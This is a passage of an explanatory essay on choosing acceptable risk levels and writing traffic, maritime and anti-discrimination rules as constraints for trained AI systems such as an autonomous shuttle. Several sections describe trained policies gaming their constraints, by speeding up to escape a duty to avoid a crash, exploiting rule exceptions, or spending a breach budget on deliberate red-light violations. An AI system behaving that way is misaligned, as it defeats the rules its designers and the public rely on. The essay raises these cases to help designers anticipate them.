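In an invented example, a tighter limit would cost a large shuttle operator £3 million a year and prevent one death a year, valued at £2 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is 1.5. Plain cost-benefit analysis sets the disproportion factor $k$ at 1, so it rejects the tighter limit. If $k$ is 2, the company would have to spend up to £4 million to prevent the death, so ALARP requires the tighter limit. Tightening the limit again would cost another £3 million a year but prevent only one death every two years. The benefit would be £1 million a year and the ratio 3, so the company need not tighten it further.

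As the steps become smaller, the lost earnings per death prevented approach the slope of $R$ at the limit. Constrained training can estimate this slope. In OpenAI's example of the car fined for each collision, the fine that the algorithm settles on is roughly the extra reward the car could earn if one more collision were permitted. If the reward is in pounds and the limit is in deaths, the company should keep lowering $d$ until the fine reaches $kV$, or £4 million per death in the illustration. This works only if the reward includes everything that the company gains or loses by driving more carefully. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* counts the net sacrifice. If the tighter limit also saved £1 million a year in repairs, its cost would fall from £3 million to £2 million, and even plain cost-benefit analysis would no longer reject it.

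The courts have never fixed a value for $k$. A judgment that HSE quotes says only that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Slides from a pipeline industry meeting, UKOPA (2006), put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30. In the illustration, a factor of 10 would require both steps, so the choice of $k$ can matter as much as the value of a life. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* claims only that such an analysis "can help" a company judge what is reasonably practicable.

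### An organisation's own risk appetite

Companies also have a risk appetite, which is the level of risk they are willing to take in pursuit of their aims. Typically the board approves a written statement of it, and managers turn that statement into limits for each activity. A bank's board might cap the losses from any one borrower, and a shuttle operator's might cap injuries per million kilometres. Some organisations also specify who may accept a risk. In the US Department of Defense, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high risk needs approval from a senior acquisition executive and agreement from a user representative.

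A board's risk appetite can differ from the public's because the company collects the fares while pedestrians suffer many of the injuries. Liability law reduces this difference by making companies pay compensation, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a looser limit adds a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an accident that does £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 million a year, but the expected loss to a company worth £50 million is at most £50,000 a year. If the looser limit earns the company £200,000 a year, it gains by adopting the limit, even though the expected loss to everyone else is far larger than that gain.

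Competition can also raise a company's appetite for risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They allow that Google's earlier level may have been too cautious for the public good. They object that the company changed it to avoid losing ground to OpenAI, a reason that has no bearing on whether the new level is acceptable to anyone else.

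The people exposed to a risk are not neutral judges either. *Risk Within Reason* warns that spending on risk reduction is likely to be extravagant when those who bear the risk do not share the cost. Pedestrians who never ride the shuttle might reasonably want it to travel at walking pace, even though this would slow journeys for the passengers who depend on it.

Governments usually resolve this conflict of interest by setting the level themselves. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what risks people would accept. According to *Safety Co-Option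 and Compromised National Security* (2025), because there is no socially accepted risk tolerance for AI, developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against thresholds that nobody can verify.

### Asking the people affected

Passengers and pedestrians could both deliberate about the risk level before the company decides. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, tried to build tools for this kind of deliberation as part of a £59 million programme. The programme originally planned to develop "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the actions of other AI systems against a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. Somebody would have to decide what the specification allowed. In its October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4 million for work that included ways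 for diverse groups to deliberate about safety specifications and "acceptable risk thresholds".

The call also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which nuclear engineers use to compare accidents of different sizes. Such a curve plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least $N$ people against $N$. A public that fears disasters more than scattered accidents can demand that the curve fall steeply. Designers cannot express that preference with one cost limit on total deaths, so they would need a separate limit for each size of accident.

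Markus Brill leads one of the six teams that ARIA funded, which studies how to combine people's safety preferences. He also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), on which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The researchers favour a rule called the approval-weighted veto core, which gives a group blocking power equal to its size divided by the number of people who approve the option. The group can block an option that all its members reject if its blocking power is greater than the share of options that they do not unanimously prefer to it. That share includes the option itself.

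A group could use the rule to choose $d$. Suppose that 100 people consider ten possible limits for the shuttle. Eighty would accept any of the limits. The other 20 live along the route, reject the three loosest and always prefer a stricter limit to a looser one. A majority vote would permit all ten. Under the approval-weighted rule, the residents' blocking power is 20 divided by 80, or 25 per cent. They can therefore block the two loosest limits, which are in the bottom 10 and 20 per cent of their ranking, but not the third loosest, which is in the bottom 30 per cent.

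Dong and colleagues tested the rules on real and simulated preferences. In one dataset, people had judged AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of 319 cases, majority approval let through at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under a strictly proportional rule. But in all nine political surveys, the proportional rule passed a candidate whom fewer than half of the voters approved. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems. However, none of the data concerned a numerical risk limit, and the analysis assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Residents who knew the rule might claim to reject limits they find acceptable. Someone must also still draw up the ten options and decide who votes.

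Another team, from the AI & Democracy Foundation, is working on deliberation itself. Its page *Adoption* describes designing and coordinating processes in which people help define formal safety specifications for advanced AI, but gives no results. *Why focus on deliberative processes?* acknowledges that deliberation in practice does not yet live up to its promise. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, doubts that democratic institutions yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. So far, the ARIA work has produced a theory of how to combine preferences but no published acceptable risk level for any system.

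Meanwhile, ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on building the machine learning for gatekeepers, and repurposed the part that would have applied gatekeepers in fields such as energy and telecommunications. Its 2024 call had named four kinds of output for the social research. Two of these, mathematical specifications for training and decision procedures for the organisation in charge, were intended for the cancelled part. ARIA says it made the changes because AI had advanced faster than it projected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight new projects. Those projects also need precise specifications, but proving that software is correct requires much less public debate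 than setting a tolerable rate of injury.

### Whether to state a number at all

Some legal scholars doubt that acceptable risk should be a fixed level. Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined drafts of the AI Act and argued for a standard of reasonableness, as in negligence law. In negligence cases, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. The probabilities and values are usually too uncertain to weigh precisely, so courts try to avoid an obvious disproportion between risk and precaution. The result depends on context, unlike a single number applied to all shuttles.

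They mainly argued against a stricter standard in the European Commission's 2021 draft, which required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. European medical device rules had used the same phrase, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an engineering standard that interpreted it as ALARP. Organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but to do so in a separate document, where the regulator would not see it.

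The final Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires developers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". Parliament had wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and had wanted a reference to outside stakeholders, but that text includes neither change. But another paragraph limits the duty to risks that developers can reasonably reduce. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, so they leave room for calculation even though they reject a rigid abstract standard.

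Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to the sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. They see acceptability as a value judgement that the draft Act left mostly to developers, whose views may differ greatly from the public's. They also argue that an institution has to earn trust continually, through controls, communication and accountability, rather than through a single assessment before a product goes on sale. Publishing a number might not increase trust. They mention that public mistrust of scientists seemed only to grow when Britain began requiring detailed annual reports on animal experiments.

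These are good reasons for a legislator to avoid writing one number into law, but a designer cannot avoid numbers in training. If the shuttle earns 1 point for each punctual stop and loses 500 for each injury, training will favour a policy that causes one more injury whenever it also gains more than 500 punctual stops. If the designers leave injuries out of the reward and set no limit, the weight on injuries is zero. Either way, the finished policy injures people at some average rate, and that rate follows from the designers' choices, whether or not they thought of them as choices about risk.

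In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that a public authority, not the developer, should fix the acceptable failure probability $\delta$ before a system is tested for certification. Otherwise, the value judgement stays hidden in the developer's training objective or deployment threshold. They also argue that $\delta$ cannot be derived from the system's behaviour. They compare it to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility.

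Levy and Perl's own example shows that a stated number can easily lack a justification. They adopt aviation's $10^{-9}$ per hour for a car's emergency braking system, although officials derived that figure for a single failure condition on an aircraft and nothing in the derivation concerns cars. But because Levy and Perl state the number and its origin, a reader can object to it, which would be much harder if it were implicit in the weights of a reward function.

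A stated limit can still leave room for judgement in context. The shuttle's designers could set a stricter limit near a school, or train several policies and ask a panel of passengers and residents which one is reasonable. Levy and Perl would put $\delta$ and the reasons for it in the certification record, where affected people could contest it and regulators could revise it as conditions change. This would partly address the complaint about one-off assessments. They ask only that the authority's process for reaching its decision be defensible to the people the system affects.

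## Writing legal rules as constraint functions

Using a risk level in training requires a constraint function that checks, at every step, whether the shuttle has just caused harm or broken a rule. A few legal rules can be translated almost directly into code. Legislators wrote most of the others for people, who use common sense to interpret what the rules leave unspecified, so a programmer has to specify those details with numbers.

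### A rule that comes with a formula

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the one with the $10^{-7}$ footnote, also contains a rule on cut-ins that translates very well. A cut-in happens when another vehicle or a cyclist moves more than 30 cm into the automated vehicle's lane. The rule depends on the time to collision at that moment, which is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if this time is greater than

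$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is the delay before it starts to brake, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force.

The formula follows from basic physics. A vehicle braking at $\beta$ travels $v^2/2\beta$ relative to the other vehicle before the closing speed reaches zero, and dividing this distance by $v$ gives the first term. The gap also shrinks at the full closing speed during the delay $\rho$. The brakes have about half their effect while they build up, which is roughly equivalent to full braking that starts $\tau/2$ late.

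For a vehicle with seated, belted passengers, the regulation assumes $\beta = 6$ m/s², $\rho = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.3$ s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is

$$\frac{16.7}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 \text{ seconds}$$

At that speed, 1.64 seconds is a gap of about 27 metres. The constraint function is then short:

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a collision occurs and the time to collision at the cut-in exceeded the threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

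A complete version would also check that the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, because the duty applies only in that case.

The formula sets the limit of a duty and does not measure danger. If a car cuts in 1.7 seconds ahead and the shuttle hits it, the cost is 1. If the car cuts in 1.6 seconds ahead, which is more dangerous, the cost of the same crash is 0. A programmer who misread 1.64 seconds as a minimum safe gap might assign a cost whenever the time fell below it. That would penalise the shuttle for other people's driving, even when it avoided a crash.

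Even below the threshold, the shuttle may switch from avoiding the collision to softening it only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The cost above is zero for both a gentle bump and a full-speed crash, so the designers need a second cost, such as the speed at impact, to represent this requirement. The regulation itself uses impact speed for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction, requiring the vehicle to brake enough to reduce it by at least 20 km/h.

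A policy trained on this cost alone could also learn to drive faster to escape the duty to avoid a crash. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds and the threshold is 1.18 seconds, so the shuttle must avoid the crash. At 60 km/h, the time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds and the threshold rises to 1.64 seconds, so the duty no longer applies. The regulation prevents this with separate requirements to operate at "safe speeds" and to anticipate cut-ins, but it gives no formula for either.

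Even the value of $\beta$ involves a moral choice. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the regulation uses gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in, which raises the threshold at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds. For pedestrians and cyclists it keeps 6 m/s². In effect, the shuttle must brake hard enough to throw standing passengers about to avoid hitting a cyclist, but not to avoid hitting a car. This choice is reasonable, and designers who copy the formula adopt it whether or not they notice. The valet parking rules that the European Commission added in 2026 have no threshold, so a collision with someone cutting in always has a cost of 1.

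### Collision rules at sea

Ships follow a 1972 international convention on preventing collisions, usually called COLREGS. It tells captains to proceed at a "safe speed" and take avoiding action in "ample time", but gives no number for either. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh et al., 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code in 2026 that requires autonomous ships to obey COLREGS too. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREGS were the largest contributing factor.

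Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated the main rules for two powered ships into temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Its operators include $\mathbf{G}$ ("at every future moment"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some future moment") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"), and a subscript gives a time window. Their rule for a ship that must give way to another crossing from its right amounts to this, with times in seconds:

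$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{crossing} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,130]}\,(\text{turn}) \ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,200]}\,(\text{clear})\big)$$

"Crossing" means that the two ships are on a collision course and will stay on it for at least 60 seconds if neither reacts. "Turn" means that the ship has turned right by at least 20 degrees, which is meant to be enough for the other crew to notice. "Clear" means that the ships would not collide within the next seven minutes if they held their course and speed. The rule therefore requires the ship to turn within 130 seconds of a crossing situation arising and to be clear within 200 seconds.

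None of these numbers is in COLREGS. Krasowski and Althoff supplied the 20 degrees, the 60 seconds, the seven minutes and about a dozen other values, including the three minutes over which the program predicts the other ship's possible positions to detect an emergency. They note that people must tune the values by hand so that a ship can satisfy the rules. For example, the program has to detect an encounter early enough that no emergency starts in the middle of a normal turn. That is a sensible engineering reason for choosing a number, but a court would be judging whether a captain acted in ample time, which is a different question.

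The formal version of "safe speed" was less faithful to the rule. Under COLREGS, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic, the sea and how quickly the ship can stop. The formal version replaced these factors with a fixed maximum speed. The simulated container ship could not exceed 9.5 m/s (about 18 knots), so it would comply even at full speed in thick fog, and Krasowski and Althoff left the rule out of the set they enforced.

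For training, they used action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses. A program tracks which rule applies, searches for manoeuvres that satisfy it, and offers the policy only those. They compared this with two policies trained without the mask, one that lost reward for collisions and one that also had a penalty meant to encourage compliance. They also added the mask to these two policies after training. The table gives the results on randomly generated dangerous encounters, averaged over ten training runs of each kind.

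| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Breaches per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Collision and compliance penalties | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Masked throughout training | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Collision penalty, mask added afterwards | 44.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Both penalties, mask added afterwards | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |

Applying the rules throughout reduced the share of voyages completed by only about four percentage points. Adding them after training reduced it by more than forty, probably because the mask pushed those policies into situations that were rare in their training. In 49 less dangerous encounters taken from real traffic off the US coast, adding the mask after training did little harm, and the policy masked throughout reached its goal 78.2 per cent of the time.

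The zeros measure compliance with the formal rules in a setting with two ships and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position. They do not measure the quality of the emergency manoeuvres. COLREGS does not specify how to minimise risk once a collision is imminent, so Krasowski and Althoff designed three manoeuvres themselves, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify that these minimise the risk.

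Their breach count also weights violations unevenly. A ship that should hold its course incurs one breach for every ten-second step in which it fails to, while a ship that should give way and never does incurs one breach for the whole encounter. Drifting off course for a minute therefore counts as six breaches, and ignoring a crossing ship counts as one. This is harmless when the count is zero, but a policy trained with a positive limit $d$ would learn to ignore crossing ships rather than drift off course.

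### Road rules, and complying by accident

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules in the same way. German law requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The usual formula subtracts the leader's stopping distance from the follower's, which includes the distance covered while reacting. If both vehicles brake equally well from the same speed, only the reaction distance is left. At 100 km/h, that is about 8 metres for a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds.

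Germany's schedule of fines starts at 25 metres for that speed. The computer could satisfy a faithful translation of the statute and still incur a fine on every trip, because the officials who wrote the schedule assumed human reactions. Designers who translate a rule should consider both its wording and how police and courts apply it.

A high compliance rate can also be misleading. Most formal traffic rules have the form "if this situation arises, do that", and such a rule counts as satisfied whenever the situation does not arise. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, tested an ordinary trained policy on 10,000 random encounters, using rule values taken from Krasowski and Althoff. The policy complied in 95.7 per cent of them. But a give-way rule applied in only 21 per cent of the encounters, and the policy complied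 in 78.3 per cent of those.

The remedy was to search, during training, for movements of the other ship that would make the current policy break a rule, and to train on those. Compliance where a rule applied rose to about 90 per cent. On a harder set of encounters, drawn from those the search had found, it was about 72 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the ordinary policy. But on the random encounters, the new policies reached their goal less than half the time, while the ordinary policy did so in three-quarters of cases.

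The shuttle's designers should therefore count breaches per occasion on which a rule applied, as well as per trip. Otherwise a shuttle that often breaks rules when they apply would still record few breaches on a quiet route, and the operator could meet its limit by scheduling more trips on empty roads.

### A ratio that is not the law

The four-fifths rule in US employment law shows the risk of training a system to a number taken from an official document. Federal agencies published it in 1978 as a rule of thumb in their guidelines on hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is popular with programmers largely because they can write it in one line of code.

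Suppose a company selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. The rates are 60 and 45 per cent, so the ratio is 0.75 and the company fails the screen. But picking 21 of the 40 applicants by lottery would produce a gap at least this wide about 53 per cent of the time, so the figures are no evidence that the procedure favours men. A larger employer that selected 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.83, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

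The legal test also differs from the ratio. Under the Civil Rights Act, a court asks whether a particular hiring practice causes a disparity, whether the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises researchers in algorithmic fairness for treating the rule of thumb as a definition of disparate impact. Proving that a hiring system meets the ratio, even with high statistical confidence, would not settle any of the court's three questions.

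Training with the ratio as a target makes the mistake worse, because an optimiser favours whichever way of satisfying a constraint reduces reward least. In the small example, the company could pass by rejecting one more man. That gives 11 men against 9 women, a ratio of 0.82, and helps no woman. It could also pass by using a lower cut-off score for women, which the Civil Rights Act specifically forbids. A recruiter who treated a low ratio as a warning sign would do neither, and would investigate the cause instead.

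### Vague terms

Programmers usually respond to a vague term by choosing a number, as Krasowski and Althoff did with 20 degrees. This works, and others can see the number and object to it. But nobody with legal authority has approved it, and later researchers tend to copy it. Müller and colleagues describe the values they inherited as "set based on domain knowledge". The easiest safeguard is to train with several values. If the ship behaves much the same whether it must turn 15 degrees or 30, the choice hardly matters. If it behaves very differently, someone should ask a maritime lawyer.

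Another response is to accept that the rule's terms are vague and grade how far they apply. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* describes a system based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The system gives quantities such as distance and relative speed scores between 0 and 1, then combines the scores into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". A graded cost like this is easier to learn from than a sudden jump from 0 to 1. However, someone still has to choose the curves that turn quantities into scores, and a curve is harder to dispute than a threshold. A court also has to decide whether or not a captain broke the rule, and cannot give a graded verdict.

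Ideally, the people who write a rule would define its terms. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the EU regulation nor UN Regulation No. 157 defines "safety" or "risk", although both define when risk is unreasonable. Regulators, engineers and the public can therefore agree that vehicles must be safe while meaning different things by "safe". The paper argues for explicit definitions in the regulations, but adding them would take years, and a precise definition can become outdated. As a practical compromise, the EU regulation gives numbers for its traffic scenarios, including cut-ins, and lets manufacturers depart from them if they document their own assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

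### Exceptions

A British driver must not cross a solid white line in the middle of the road. But if it is necessary and the road is clear, the Highway Code lets the driver cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. A constraint function that counted every crossing as a violation would leave the shuttle stuck behind a parked van.

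The obvious remedy is to write the exceptions into the condition. The 10 mph limit is easy to encode, but "stationary" is harder, since a van that is unloading and a van waiting at a red light are both stationary, and the shuttle should pass only the first. The programmer has to add a test, such as whether the hazard lights are on or how long the van has been there, and each test has its own parameters and can give the wrong answer. A policy rewarded for saving time may also exploit any exception. If 20 seconds without movement counts as parked, the shuttle may learn to overtake queues at slow traffic lights.

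Lists of exceptions are never complete, and regulators often leave them open on purpose. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the EU regulation limits the acceleration of a vehicle with standing passengers to 2.4 m/s², but adds that it might be appropriate to exceed this limit in some circumstances, such as an emergency. The limit is easy to code, but the exception requires an emergency detector, and the shuttle's behaviour in an emergency will depend on how well that detector works.

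### Rules that conflict

A designer can rank the rules instead of listing exceptions. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a score for how badly an action violates it. When the vehicle cannot satisfy every rule, it breaks the less important ones.

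The maritime rules need something of this kind when a third ship is involved, because COLREGS defines duties between pairs of ships. If one ship is overtaking yours while another crosses from your right, you must hold your course for the first and turn for the second. COLREGS lets ships depart from its rules to avoid immediate danger, but does not specify which duty takes priority. For this reason Krasowski and Althoff, like Müller and colleagues, limited their work to two ships, and *Staying on Spec* (2026), whose method monitors compliance in real time, also treats encounters as pairs.

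Lercher and colleagues extended the rules to more ships using a priority order that may be partial, in which some pairs of rules can be unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. They illustrate this with two robots that meet in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision comes first, while keeping a clear distance and staying inside a marked area are unranked relative to each other. Either robot may therefore pass close to the other or leave the marked area, but it must not cause a collision to avoid doing so.

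A partial order suits the law because legislators rarely rank everything. It also handles amendments well. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding a priority can make legal plans illegal but never makes an illegal plan legal. If the new priority contradicts the old ones, the order contains a loop, which the regulator can use to locate the contradiction. With a weighted sum of penalties, changing one weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In tests on seven encounters of two to four ships, Lercher and colleagues traced every breach to a conflicting duty of higher or unranked priority, or to the lack of any compliant manoeuvre.

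Seven encounters is a small test. The ships also have to exchange proposed plans, and the number of combined plans grows exponentially with the number of ships. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a constrained Markov decision process limits costs but does not rank them. Designers would need to define a separate cost for each rule and train in stages, reducing the most important cost first and then the next without letting the first rise again.

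Ranking does not remove the need for exceptions either. Suppose the shuttle's rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing the solid line second and punctuality third. Behind the parked van, the shuttle will wait for ever, because waiting obeys the first two rules. If the designers rank punctuality above the line rule, the shuttle will cross the line whenever that saves a second. Only a written exception gives the behaviour any driver would expect. A strict ranking also lets the smallest improvement in a higher rule outweigh any loss in a lower one. This is awkward when almost every action slightly changes the chance of a collision.

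### Different countries

The EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and those rules differ between countries even when they set numerical limits. A driver passing a cyclist in a town must leave at least 1.5 metres in Germany and 1 metre in France. In Britain, the Highway Code advises 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, but this is not a legal requirement.

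Temporal logic handles such differences well, because the formula stays the same and only the value changes. The trained policy is harder to adapt. A shuttle trained with a 1-metre rule has learned to pass cyclists at 1 metre, and changing the value in a settings file does not change that behaviour. The designers can train a separate policy for each country, which multiplies the testing, or include the local values in the state and train one policy on all of them. They can also apply the strictest value everywhere, but a shuttle that must leave 1.5 metres in a narrow French street may be stuck behind a bicycle for the rest of its route. This last option is also impossible where countries require different actions, not just different values, because there is then no strictest value to apply.

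International approval rules help with part of this. UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from cars to buses and heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a manufacturer may need only one safety argument for many markets. Traffic laws will still differ between countries, however, so the shuttle will need to identify which country it is in.

### A budget of breaches

The most serious objection is that a cost limit can permit violations that the law forbids, even when the rule itself has been translated perfectly. Traffic law forbids running any red light, but a cost limit of $d = 0.01$ red lights run per trip permits an average of one violation every hundred trips, or ten a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day. No official has the power to grant this allowance, and an operator could not use it as a defence in court.

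Even good human drivers sometimes run red lights, but people mostly do so by mistake, and their mistakes fall more or less at random. A trained policy maximises reward, so it will run the ten red lights its limit allows where doing so adds the most reward, at the junctions with the longest waits on the days when the shuttle is late. Its breaches are therefore closer to planned than accidental, even if their expected number is the same as for the human driver.

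Setting $d = 0$ is the natural remedy, and the masked ships show that it can work. It requires a program that checks actions before the policy takes them, which in turn requires a model of how other traffic behaves, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. A zero limit on every rule also leaves no permissible policy when two duties conflict, so the designers need a rulebook as well. Finally, a zero limit makes no exception for breaches that are nobody's fault, such as when a lorry skids into the shuttle and pushes it over the stop line at a red light.

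One way to deal with the last problem, based on the cut-in formula, is to assign a cost only to breaches that the vehicle could have avoided. The designers would then have to work out where the duty ends for each rule, as the European Commission did with reaction times and braking rates. This is a lot of work, and a company that defines "avoidable" for itself will be tempted to define it narrowly.

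Risk of harm needs different treatment from rule-breaking. Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, where no risk is acceptable, from the relative safety that engineers use, where a low enough risk is acceptable. The EU regulation applies the relative idea to harm, since it requires only freedom from unreasonable risk, but it requires compliance with traffic rules without mentioning any tolerance. The shuttle's constraints can follow the same division, with a limit of zero for avoidable breaches and a positive limit for injuries that may still happen when the shuttle has obeyed every rule. Training will rarely reach exactly zero, and a policy that still runs 3 red lights in 10,000 trips has a defect that the company should report and try to fix, even if human drivers run red lights far more often.

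## Writing ethical requirements as constraints

A company can obey every traffic rule, keep its shuttles within an approved injury rate, and still put most of the danger on a few people. Suppose that 1,000 people use the roads around the campus, and that their average risk of death from the shuttles may not exceed 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$) per year. One policy exposes everybody to exactly that risk. Another exposes 990 people to $0.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the other ten, who cross where the shuttle drives fastest, to $50.5 \times 10^{-6}$. In millionths, the second policy's average is

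$$\frac{990 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 50.5}{1000} = 1$$

Both policies meet the limit exactly, but under the second, ten people bear about a hundred times as much risk as their neighbours. If driving fast past those ten people saves time, training will produce the second policy.

One fix is to record a separate cost for each group of road users and give each group its own limit. A constrained Markov decision process can handle this without any change to the method. Each added limit shrinks the set of permitted policies. How well the limits protect people depends on how the designers define the groups. A limit of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the ten people who use the fast crossing would rule out the second policy, but the same limit for all 500 pedestrians would not, because the average across that group is $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

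The other fix is to limit the risk to the worst-off person, which amounts to giving everyone a personal limit. Setting it at $10^{-6}$ makes the average limit redundant and permits the fewest policies. A looser value, such as $5 \times 10^{-6}$, allows some inequality but still excludes the second policy. A simulator contains no actual residents, so the designers would have to invent a highly exposed one, such as a pupil who uses the fast crossing twice a day.

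Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. Suppose the only alternative is a detour that cuts the risk for the ten to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ but raises everyone else's to $10^{-6}$. The average is then $1.04 \times 10^{-6}$, slightly over the limit, so somebody has to decide which limit to relax. Replacing these limits with one on the gap in risk between people would be a mistake, because a policy that exposed all 1,000 people to a risk of $50.5 \times 10^{-6}$ would satisfy it.

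### Driving as risk management

Much of the debate about the ethics of driverless vehicles concerns the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) argues that this focus is too narrow. Vehicles rarely face two options whose outcomes are certain, but they constantly make small choices about lane position and following distance, and each choice moves some risk from one person to another. Goodall would have the vehicle multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and compare the totals.

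Investigators can retrace this calculation after a crash, and it always produces a recommended action. In Goodall's example of the problem with strictly ranked rules, a vehicle required to avoid other vehicles wherever possible might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing one, even though braking would have led to only a low-speed bump.

Goodall acknowledges the weaknesses, giving the example of a vehicle in the middle lane that moves away from a large truck and towards a small car because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and none of them agreed to this. If people on low incomes drive most of the small, cheap cars, the rule may also discriminate against them without anyone intending it.

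He also suggests that the value of a life should rise more steeply than the probability of death. Squaring each person's risk is a simple way to do this. In the campus example, the sum of squares is 1,000 for the equal policy and 25,750 for the unequal one, a difference that doesn't appear in the average. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) builds on Goodall's approach but leaves the level of acceptable risk to negotiation across society.

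### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) implements risk management in working software. The planner generates many possible trajectories (paths with speeds), scores them, follows the best one for a tenth of a second, and then repeats the process. It does not learn a policy by reinforcement learning, but designers could use its formulas as cost functions in training.

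For each trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to every road user nearby. A neural network predicts where each one will be, as a cloud of more and less likely positions, and the collision probability $p$ is the share of the cloud that overlaps the vehicle. The harm $H$ is the probability that the collision would cause a serious injury, based on US crash records. It depends mainly on how sharply the crash changes a person's speed. If two parties with masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ collide, and $u$ is their speed relative to each other just before impact, the speed of party A changes by

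$$\frac{u\,m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

The lighter party's speed therefore changes more. If a three-tonne shuttle hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the shuttle's by less than 1. In the model, pedestrians and cyclists also suffer more harm than people in vehicles for the same change in speed. A person's risk $R$ is the highest value of $p \times H$ over the trajectory.

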